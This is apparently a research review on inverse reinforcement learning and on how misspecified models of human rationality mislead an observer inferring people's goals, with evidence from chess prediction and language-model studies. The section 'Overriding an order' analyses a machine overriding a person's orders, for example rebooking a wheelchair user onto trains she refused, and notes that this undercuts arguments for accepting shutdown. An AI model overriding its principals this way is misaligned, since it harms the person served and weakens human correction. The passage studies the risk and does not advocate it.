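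Even a simple choice of route can violate the condition. Suppose the road north leads to two shops, which are worth θ and 10 − θ to a woman, and the road south leads to a café worth 6. If θ is 1, she goes north for the second shop. If θ is 5, both shops are worth 5, so she goes south. If θ is 9, she goes north for the first shop. An observer that sees her go north can explain it about equally well with a low θ or a high one, and a small error in its model could switch it from one explanation to the other. Hong and colleagues give a small grid example with the same pattern, and warn that relying on the guarantee where the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone knowing.

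Even where the condition holds, the guarantee may be too loose to be useful. If a person misjudges how the world works by an amount Δ, D is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)², where γ is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one step of delay. In one of the paper's experiments, there are five actions, rewards go up to 4 and γ is 0.98, so the multiplier is 100,000. A Δ of 0.01 would therefore allow a D of 1,000, but the observer's squared error can never exceed 9 because it considers only goals worth between 1 and 4. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula of how large the errors are.

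In three small grids, simulated people could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer one worth 1. Some underestimated the risk of slipping off course, and others discounted the future too steeply. The observer treated them all as noisily rational and tried to infer the value of the distant goal. Its error rose with the size of the bias, and whenever D was small, the error was small too. The same held in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, where the observer tried to infer the landing pad's position from pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

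Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that took them for competent pilots would presumably place the pad too close to the middle. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human. They gave the observer a series of models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the imitator. The closer the model was to the imitator, the more accurately the observer located the pad, and small errors in the model never produced large errors in the inferred goal.

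This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The goal was a single number, and every model was a blend of perfect piloting and the right answer, so the models could err only toward perfect piloting. The researchers measured how far the inferred goal was from the true one, not how much a person would lose if a machine acted on the inferred goal. They explain that no general bound on that loss is possible, because some environments greatly amplify a small disagreement about rewards.

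### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) give the observer unlimited data and ask which wrong assumptions about the person can never lead it to infer a goal materially different from the true one. Their stricter standard requires the inferred reward function to rank every possible policy in the same order as the true one, while their looser standard requires only that the two agree about which policies are best.

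| What the observer assumes | Errors that leave the whole ranking intact | Errors that leave the best policies intact |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule | A wrong β | Any, if the person takes the best action most often in every situation |
| Maximum causal entropy (reward plus a bonus for randomness) | A wrong weight on the bonus | No simple description |

A wrong β is harmless because it only stretches or shrinks the inferred rewards. Suppose three meals are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a man whose β is 2. The log-odds of his choosing the first over the second are 2 × (3 − 2) = 2, and those of the second over the third are 2 × (2 − 0) = 4. An observer that assumes β is 1 will infer gaps of 2 and 4 between the meals, twice the real gaps of 1 and 2, but it will still get the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps right.

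As the last column shows, an observer that assumes the Boltzmann rule can tolerate quite large departures from it. A man who orders his favourite meal 50 per cent of the time, his least favourite 30 per cent and the other 20 per cent does not follow the rule, but the observer will still identify his favourite. This tolerance does not extend to a chess player who finds the winning move only 30 per cent of the time in a hard position. An observer that assumes perfect rationality has no such tolerance. If it sees someone choose two different meals on two occasions, it has to conclude that the meals are equally good, so a single slip is enough to mislead it.

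Under every standard model, assuming the wrong discount rate misleads the observer about what a person wants. Suppose a woman can have a reward worth 2 to her now or one worth 4 in two steps' time, and each step of delay halves a reward's value to her, so waiting is worth 4 × 0.5² = 1. With β = 1, she takes the immediate reward 73 per cent of the time, from which an observer can infer that she values it 1 more than waiting. If the observer assumes that each step reduces a reward's value by only a tenth, it solves 2 − 0.9² × R = 1 and concludes that the later reward R is worth about 1.2. If she could have either reward immediately, the observer would recommend the one worth 2, although she likes the other twice as much.

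The same is true of a wrong belief about how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, since researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily and may have no way to check it afterwards. The later paper *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* restates the finding that maximum causal entropy is robust only to a wrong weight.

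But "not tolerated" covers small errors as well as large ones. If the observer in the example had assumed a rate of 0.51 instead of 0.5, it would have put the later reward at 3.8, close to the true 4. That assumption still fails the test because the two rates can predict different choices for people who are almost indifferent. A woman who values the later reward at 7.9 should take the immediate one at a rate of 0.5 and wait at a rate of 0.51, yet the two choices differ in value by less than 3 per cent. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their standard requires exact agreement and that a nearly correct rate should presumably give a nearly correct goal.

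Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. They conclude that even very mild misspecification of the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

They also criticise the way Hong and colleagues measured distance. If a woman values tea at 0.01 and coffee at 0, and the observer infers the reverse, the two sets of values are almost the same but lead to opposite choices. If the observer instead infers 100 for tea and 0 for coffee, the values are far apart but lead to the same choice. They add that the earlier guarantee assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity should hold.

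These criticisms are fair, but the newer scale does not measure how much is at stake. Suppose a woman chooses tea 51 per cent of the time and the observer's model is off by just enough to make coffee look like her favourite. With only two options, the inferred goal is the opposite of hers, so the error counts as the largest possible. She will hardly notice if she is close to indifferent, but the same mistake could be serious if she cares a great deal and chooses very erratically. The distance is the same in both cases.

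The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues show that when behaviour changes smoothly with the goal, as it mostly did for their simulated people, errors in the inferred goal are on average proportionate to errors in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every goal a person might have, and find that mild errors in the model are enough to break it.

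### When mistakes reveal more than good decisions

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person can reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer knows the bias.

In one example, a person can walk around a hole in the ice to reach a distant reward worth 4, or take a nearby reward that is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational person goes for the distant reward in both cases, so the observer can't tell which value the nearby reward has. A short-sighted person who looks only five steps ahead takes the nearby reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing. An observer that knows how far ahead she looks can therefore tell the two cases apart. Good decisions are often the same for many different goals, and the observer can't tell those goals apart by watching them.

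The same thing happened in a driving simulation, where a driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The observer had to infer which of four weights she put on keeping up her speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight. Those who planned three or five steps ahead pulled off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The observer typically gave the true weight a probability of about 50 per cent after watching a driver who planned three steps ahead, but only 25 per cent, the same as guessing, after watching one who planned seven.

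Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of bias in 20 small random environments. With enough observations, each kind except a form of loss aversion revealed more about goals than perfect rationality did, for at least one strength of the bias. But many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The researchers suggest that people might learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but did not test this with real people.

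The observer loses its advantage if it gets the bias wrong. Suppose the short-sighted woman takes the nearby reward because she cannot see the better, distant one. An observer that treats her as noisily rational will infer that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one. In the random environments, treating biased people as noisily rational often left the observer worse off than if it had never watched them.

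The maze with two exits shows that watching an agent can make an observer's guesses worse. In the hard maze, shallow planners usually head for blue whichever exit they prefer, but the strict observer still gives a probability of 0.90 that they prefer blue. Chan and colleagues score an observer by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth, so lower is better. If half of these agents prefer orange, the strict observer scores 0.11 on those that prefer blue and 2.30 on those that prefer orange, an average of 1.20. An observer that ignored the agents' movements and stayed at 0.50 would score 0.69.

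The observer's model need not be exact to avoid this. In many of the simulations, an observer that knew the right kind of bias did better than one using the Boltzmann rule, even if it had the strength of the bias wrong. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount and a fixed horizon, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. But a rough model mainly limits the damage, and Chan and colleagues note that the observer still needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

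### Overriding an order

A wrong model of the person matters more once the observer can act on it. A machine that always follows orders does exactly as well as the person who gives them. Hadfield-Menell (2021) shows in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on work with Milli and others, that a machine can do better than the person only by deviating from her orders.

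Suppose a woman orders a machine to take one of two options a hundred times, and 20 of her orders are wrong. A machine that always obeys gets 80 choices right. A machine with a good model of her might override 15 orders, 12 of them wrong and 3 right, and get 80 + 12 − 3 = 89 choices right. A machine with a poor model might also override 15 orders, but 4 of them wrong and 11 right, and get only 80 + 4 − 11 = 73. When every choice matters equally, overriding her improves the result only if more than half of the overridden orders were wrong. Both machines override 15 orders, so counting overrides would not show which one has the better model.

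More evidence may not correct a machine whose model leaves out something the person cares about. Hadfield-Menell shows that such a machine will continue to make bad choices with some probability indefinitely. For example, a machine might book train journeys for a woman who uses a wheelchair, with a model that includes speed and price but not whether a station has a lift. On most routes she orders the fastest train. On one route the fastest train stops at a station without a lift, so she orders a slower one. The machine infers that she values speed and that her orders on that route are mistakes, and it books the faster train. Every order she gives on the other routes makes it more confident. It cannot learn that she needs a lift, because its model cannot represent whether a station has one.

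This also weakens the earlier argument that a machine unsure of people's values has a reason to let them switch it off, because the machine in the example has become sure by interpreting good evidence through a bad model. Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions under which single-mindedly pursuing any fixed but incomplete description of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for her. The things she cares about compete for the same resources, so a machine that single-mindedly pursues some of them will take resources from those the description omits.

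### Demonstrators who fall short

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces a model of how people make mistakes with a weaker assumption, a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. If a driver who always takes the motorway is at most 0.1 short, the observer rules out every reward function that would make another road more than 0.1 better. A second driver with different habits lets the observer rule out others. It keeps the reward functions that no demonstrator's behaviour has ruled out.

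They prove that this can recover the reward functions that fit the best policy even if no demonstrator is close to that policy, as long as the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough. They also construct cases in which two standard methods keep a fixed error however good the data become. One fits a separate β to each demonstrator, and the other relies on a ranking of demonstrators from worst to best.

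The weak point is the limit. If a driver is assumed to be at most 0.1 short but is really 0.3 short, the observer may rule out the true reward function, and adding demonstrators will never bring it back. A very cautious limit avoids this but rules out few reward functions. For a task with a clear score, a limit on someone's overall performance may be much easier to estimate than the cause of each mistake. A chess player's rating measures roughly how well she plays, though it doesn't explain why she missed a trap. Estimating how far a person falls short in choosing a career would be harder, because that requires some idea of what she wanted from it.

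Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer that can choose where to watch the expert, for instance by changing the road conditions in a driving simulator. It picks the conditions that should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward function, and needs up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. The main results assume that the expert follows a noisy but optimal policy and that the observer knows how noisy it is. If that is wrong, the guarantees still hold, with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of that policy. This supports the view that a wrong model misleads the observer in proportion to how wrong it is, but the error could still be large for a person with a strong bias.

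### What to measure in people

The observer is misled most when its model leaves out something that consistently makes the person act as though she had a different goal. A wrong estimate of how erratic she is mostly changes the scale of the inferred rewards, but leaving out her short-sightedness, a false belief or one of her concerns can change their order. More observations of the same kind then make the observer more confident in the wrong answer, as with the chess player who repeats a bad move from a book. Such a model can still predict most of what she does.

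Researchers could find out how common these errors are by giving people goals that the observer does not know. Chan and colleagues decided against testing real people partly because an experimenter who asks people for their goals may misinterpret the answers in the same way as the observer. Assigning the goals and paying people to achieve them largely avoids this problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did so with five people, which is too few to compare one model of human limits with another.

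In a larger experiment, researchers could give several hundred people different goals in tasks that are hard to plan, and fit several models to the same behaviour. Some models would treat mistakes as noise, while others would attribute them to a short planning horizon, false beliefs or limited attention. The researchers would measure how well each model predicted new actions, and how much each person would lose if a machine pursued the inferred goal for her in a situation new to her. If the loss fell steadily as predictions improved, whichever way the models were wrong, Hong and colleagues' optimism would be justified for tasks of that kind. If models that predicted equally well led to very different losses, accurate predictions would not guarantee a small loss.

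Studies that assign goals are limited because someone paid to reach the landing pad knows what she is trying to do and has no mixed feelings about it, unlike the smoker or a woman putting off a task she cares about. To study goals like theirs, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and compare what they did with what they later said they were glad to have done. The researchers would still have to decide how much weight to give the later judgement.

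## Whether more computing power helps the observer

A more powerful observer could simulate more kinds of mind, predict people's behaviour more accurately, or better separate their goals from their mistakes. It might improve at one of these but not the others, so each improvement needs its own evidence. No study has tested a superintelligent observer. The nearest stand-ins are chess programs, which play far better than any person but do nothing else, and language models, which contain a great deal of information about people but still make errors about them.

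### The cost of simulating a mind

In inverse planning, an observer simulates how the agent would plan for each goal it might have, then checks which simulations match what the agent did. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, give the cost of doing this exactly:

cost ∝ G × B × T

Here G is the number of possible goals, B is the agent's planning budget at each step, and T is the number of steps. With 5 goals, a budget of 100 positions per step and 10 steps, the observer has to examine 5,000 positions. With 800 goals, it has to examine 800,000.

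The budget in this formula is the agent's, so an agent that plans only a few steps ahead takes less computation to simulate than one that plans further. Suppose a chess player has 30 moves to choose from in every position. Looking two moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means considering 900 sequences, and looking six ahead means considering 729 million. A system that can do the six-move search could do the two-move search 810,000 times over. Computing power is therefore unlikely to stop a superintelligent system from simulating people's limited planning, as Griffiths wants it to do. Assuming that people plan perfectly would take far more computation, because the observer would have to solve chess completely to know what a perfect player would do.

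An observer that is unsure of the person's computing budget has to try several. Latent inference budget models run a single search instead of repeating it for each budget.

The number of goals is a bigger problem. In Block Words, the spelling game with lettered blocks, 9 to 11 blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. Human goals have many more parts. If a goal were a list of 20 things that a person either wants or does not want, there would be about a million possible goals, and each additional item would double that number. A computer a million times faster would let the observer consider only 20 more items.

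People guess goals without going through every possibility, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an observer that works similarly. At each step, the observer uses a simple model of English spelling to propose words that could be finished from the blocks already stacked. It then uses inverse planning to remove the words that would make the agent's moves look foolish. If the agent puts an *i* on top of *n* and *k*, the observer may guess "pink". If the agent then puts a *t* on top of the *p*, it would have to take the *t* off again to spell "pink", so the observer drops that guess.

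This observer can work with only two guesses at a time, while exact inference has to track between 145 and 807 words. In the example with 800 goals, this observer would examine about 13,000 positions instead of 800,000, even if it simulated every new guess from the beginning.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the observer's guesses with those of 100 people who watched the same moves. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical guesses, the observer scored 0.35 against people, exact inference scored 0.31, and people scored 0.44 against one another. The observer's advantage is small, and the researchers had tuned the observer to resemble people. It was about as accurate as exact inference.

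Extra computation soon stopped improving accuracy. The observer gave the true word an average probability of 0.15 with two guesses, 0.18 with ten, and 0.18 with fifty. This is probably because the first few moves fit many words, and more simulation cannot show which one the agent has in mind.

The method saves so much work because the observer already knows which letters tend to go together. An observer of real people would need similar knowledge about human goals, such as that someone boiling a kettle may want tea. It could not find a goal it never proposed, no matter how many minds it could simulate.

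### Predicting chess moves

Chess is a good test of whether a machine that outplays people can also predict them. Programs had clearly overtaken the best human players by 2005. People played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, and every move was recorded.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) first tried to predict human chess moves with 15 versions of Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, each searching to a different depth. The deepest-searching versions best predicted the moves of players of almost every rating, including fairly weak ones. If weak players thought like a strong engine that stops early, the shallow versions should have predicted their moves best. Every version also predicted strong players better than weak ones.

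Leela, a chess engine that learns by playing against itself, predicted human moves better than Stockfish did. But each version predicted moves about equally well for players of every rating, so none matched the distinctive play of a particular skill level.

A powerful system may misunderstand people if it models them as versions of itself with less time to think, because the two make different mistakes. A chess engine that searches only two moves deep checks every reply within that depth, while a person considers a few moves that look natural and may miss an obvious capture.

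McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had more success with Maia, a set of nine neural networks based on Leela's design. They trained each network on games between people in a different rating range. The ranges ran from 1100 to 1900, on a site where the average rating was 1525. Maia predicts a move directly from the position and recent moves, without searching ahead. It was much more accurate than either engine, and each network was most accurate for players rated close to those it was trained on. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model how players think.

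*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor, Maia-3, and compared it with earlier systems on 884,049 positions from fast online games. Parameters are the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, so their count is a rough measure of its size.

| System | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
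| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

More computing power made surprisingly little difference. The small Maia-3 beat GPT-3.5, which has 35,000 times as many parameters, although GPT-3.5 was not designed for chess. Making Maia-3 about 16 times larger added 1.7 percentage points, and letting Allie search ahead added 0.2. Monroe and colleagues attribute much of their success to a design that suits the geometry of a chessboard. They also used it to make Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, but trained that version on the engine's own games. The design can therefore learn to play well or to predict people, depending on its training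 games.

Better information about the player can help more than a bigger network. A version of *Otter* (2026) that used only the position predicted 47.6 per cent of human moves. The full version, which also uses the earlier moves and the time on the clock, predicted 55.2 per cent. These figures and those in the table come from different games. Knowing who is playing also helps. *Matilda* (2026) reports that researchers raised the original Maia's accuracy by 4 to 5 points by training it further on one player's games. That required at least 5,000 games, but a later method works with about 20.

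No system could predict close to 100 per cent of an amateur's moves. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the same amateur will not always play the same move in the same position. If she takes with her knight 60 per cent of the time and with her bishop 40 per cent, even a perfect model of her will be wrong 40 per cent of the time. It is therefore hard to say how much of the remaining 43 per cent a superintelligent observer could predict.

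Chess also makes prediction unusually easy to study. The rules fix the goal, every position is fully visible, and the observer can learn from hundreds of millions of games. Nobody has comparable records of people choosing careers or trying to cure cancer.

### Situations the observer has never seen

To help someone, an observer has to know what that person would do in new situations as well as familiar ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on how well an observer can predict this. The paper is about AI systems, but its mathematics applies to any agent that takes the best action according to its own model of the world.

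These assumptions make the observer's job fairly easy. The observer has as much data as it wants about the agent's decisions and their results in a familiar setting, and it knows what the agent is trying to achieve. It also knows that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in that setting.

The paper's main example is a medical AI, but the example also works with a human doctor. Suppose she chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. She then starts seeing patients who take another drug, which gives them all the same blood pressure. The table gives the success rates she would expect under two models of the disease, calculated from the paper's example.

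| Her model of the disease | A, usual patients | B, usual patients | A, with the other drug | B, with the other drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything that happens to her usual patients, so the observer cannot tell which one she believes. It therefore cannot predict whether she will give the new patients A or B, even though it knows she wants to cure them.

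Without evidence, the success rate she expects from B could be anywhere from 100 points below A's to 100 points above it. Evidence from her usual patients lets the observer narrow this range to between 40 points below and 80 points above. If her beliefs about those patients may be slightly wrong, the range in the paper's calculation widens to between 55 points below and 88 points above.

Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out an action in a new situation of this kind. Whenever the condition fails, they can construct two models that fit all the evidence, where the action is best in only one of them. More computing power cannot resolve this, because the evidence fits both models. Watching the agent in more settings does help. But the observer can rule out nothing if it knows only that something has changed, not how. The same is true if it does not know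 the agent's goal and can assume nothing about how that goal relates to what the observer can measure.

These limits apply to an observer that relies on behaviour alone. A real observer might know that doctors usually learn the first model at medical school, or might ask her. Computing power could help it work out which question to ask or which new setting to watch. However, people also misjudge the effects of their actions in familiar settings, so they will often be harder to predict than the agents in these theorems.

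### How rational language models take people to be

Language models learn something about how people decide from what people write. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate this learned picture is. It used 9,831 choices between gambles from an existing psychology dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. A typical problem might offer $50 for certain or a 60 per cent chance of $100. The gamble has the higher expected value, $60, but many people would take the $50.

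The researchers asked five models to reason step by step and then predict what a person would choose. They correlated the predictions with people's real choices and with the choices of a rule that always picks the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
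| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People's real choices | 0.48 | – |

The stronger models followed the rule much more closely, but Llama-3-70B predicted people about as well as GPT-4o did. Extra reasoning had a similar effect on GPT-4 Turbo. Without it, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the rule and 0.60 with people's choices. Reasoning first raised these to 0.93 and 0.64, so the model used most of the extra computation to work out what a rational person would do. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to people's actual choices when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead.

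In a second test, the models ranked 47 choices, such as someone taking one sweet instead of two others, by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings and 0.95 with those of a rational model. People's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the rational model's. GPT-4o therefore interpreted choices almost exactly as people do, which means that it also treated the people choosing as rational. The test could not show whether these interpretations were right, because it did not include anyone's real preferences.

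Liu and colleagues suggest that models may get this impression from books and articles that editors have corrected. They also acknowledge that they did not ask people to predict the same gambles, so we do not know whether people would have done better.

These models date from 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the study directly on 2026 models. The most similar later work gives mixed results. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and the others average 36, the best answer is about 24, but a player who expects everyone to reason perfectly will choose 0 and probably lose.

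The models played in a more sophisticated way than people had in earlier experiments. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that the models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, overrated people's strategic thinking. But HSE University, where several of the researchers work, says that the models adjusted to their opponents and chose higher numbers against first-year students. It adds that they failed to find the dominant strategy in a two-player version. The lower number always wins in that version, so choosing 0 can never lose. A model can therefore overestimate other players' reasoning and still miss a simple strategy itself.

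Other errors go in a different direction. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini simulated people choosing between lotteries, and both were more cautious than the real participants. Their answers were even less realistic in Chinese, although Chinese was closer to the language most participants used every day. Assuming that people are a little less rational would not fix both this error and the one Liu and colleagues found.

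Researchers have also studied the choices language models make for themselves, rather than their predictions about people. These choices matter if an observer simulates a person by asking a model to choose in her place. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models choices between a standard product and a premium one. As with people, describing the purchase as a treat made the models choose the premium product more often. A leading theory of this effect in people is that the description makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. A simulated shopper might therefore make the same choice as a real one but react quite differently when the price goes up.

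Sun and colleagues found that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably produced more humanlike choices. Bini and Jin (2026) report that more advanced models gave more humanlike answers in tasks about preferences, but often more rational ones in tasks about beliefs. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), people chose much less consistently between losses than between gains, while Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash chose more consistently between losses.

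Training on the right data seems to improve predictions of human choices more than using a larger model does. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers trained a language model on people's choices between gambles and predicted them about as well as simple machine-learning models had. Centaur (2025) extends this approach to human choices from many psychology experiments. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) used a model trained on arithmetic problems in which numbers appeared about as often as they do in everyday life. That model predicted human choices better than many psychological theories did, while a general model with 65 billion parameters and no training on such choices predicted them poorly.

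### Learning one person's preferences

An observer also has to learn what a particular person wants. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini and Claude on simulated investors who divided their money between two assets. A fair coin decided which asset paid out. Each investor had a certain degree of risk aversion and of disappointment aversion (giving extra weight to the worse outcome). The models saw up to 125 of an investor's past choices and then recommended choices for her in 25 new cases.

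For a fairly typical investor, GPT-5's recommendations were within 5 per cent of the best ones after only five examples, but another 120 examples did not improve them. GPT-5 learned her aversion to risk but not her aversion to disappointment. Its recommendations implied that she had almost no aversion to disappointment, as if she followed the standard theory of rational choice. Gemini improved mainly for investors who strongly disliked disappointment, while Claude learned both traits for most investors.

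Three standard machine-learning methods, all far simpler than a language model, also improved steadily with more examples. The past choices therefore contained information that GPT-5 failed to use. A more powerful general system was worse at learning the investors' preferences than a small program designed to find patterns in data. But the investors were simulated and always chose what was best for them, so none of the systems had to identify a mistake.

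### Better predictions with the same ambiguity

Better prediction of the investors' choices also doesn't settle whether disappointment aversion is part of what they want. Kim and colleagues treat it as part of what an investor wants, and use a formula that gives the better of two equally likely outcomes a weight of 1 / (2 + β). If β is 0.9, the weight is about 0.34 instead of 0.5.

Suppose such an investor values each pound equally and can either take £40 for certain or toss a fair coin for £100. She values the toss at about £34 and takes the £40. Perhaps she knows the odds and hates being disappointed, in which case an adviser should leave her alone. Or perhaps she doesn't mind disappointment but thinks she is unlucky and will win only 34 per cent of the time. The adviser should then tell her the real odds, because the toss is worth £50 to her.

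Both explanations predict the same choice for every bet on a fair coin, so an observer could predict all her bets and still not know which advice to give. She could tell the observer what odds she believes she has, but it would have to trust her answer. Christiano makes the same point about behaviour in general with his easy goal inference problem.

Computing power can help find mistakes once somebody has supplied the goal. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict when players would blunder, using Stockfish's evaluation of each position to define a blunder. A strong engine can detect errors that the player and most spectators would miss. But Stockfish evaluates moves on the assumption that the player wants to win, so if a father is letting his daughter beat him, a deeper search will only label his losing moves as mistakes more reliably.

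The test with sweets is the best evidence that more capable systems might learn to make this distinction. The correlation between the models' inferences and people's rose with the models' capability, from 0.66 for the weakest to 0.97 for GPT-4o. If human judgement is the right standard, that is real progress. However, people overrate one another's rationality, and GPT-4o was badly wrong about how people choose between gambles. Liu and colleagues suggest training one model to match what people expect of others and another to match how people behave. An observer meant to help would need both, and would still have to decide which differences between them were mistakes.

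More computing power can also make a bad assumption more harmful. The strict observer in the two-exit example grew surer of the wrong goal with every hard maze, and a faster observer would get through more mazes and grow surer still. A superintelligent observer might eventually find a rule for separating goals from mistakes that nobody has thought of. It would still need a way to tell whether the rule was right, and more accurate predictions would not help if rival rules predicted the same behaviour.
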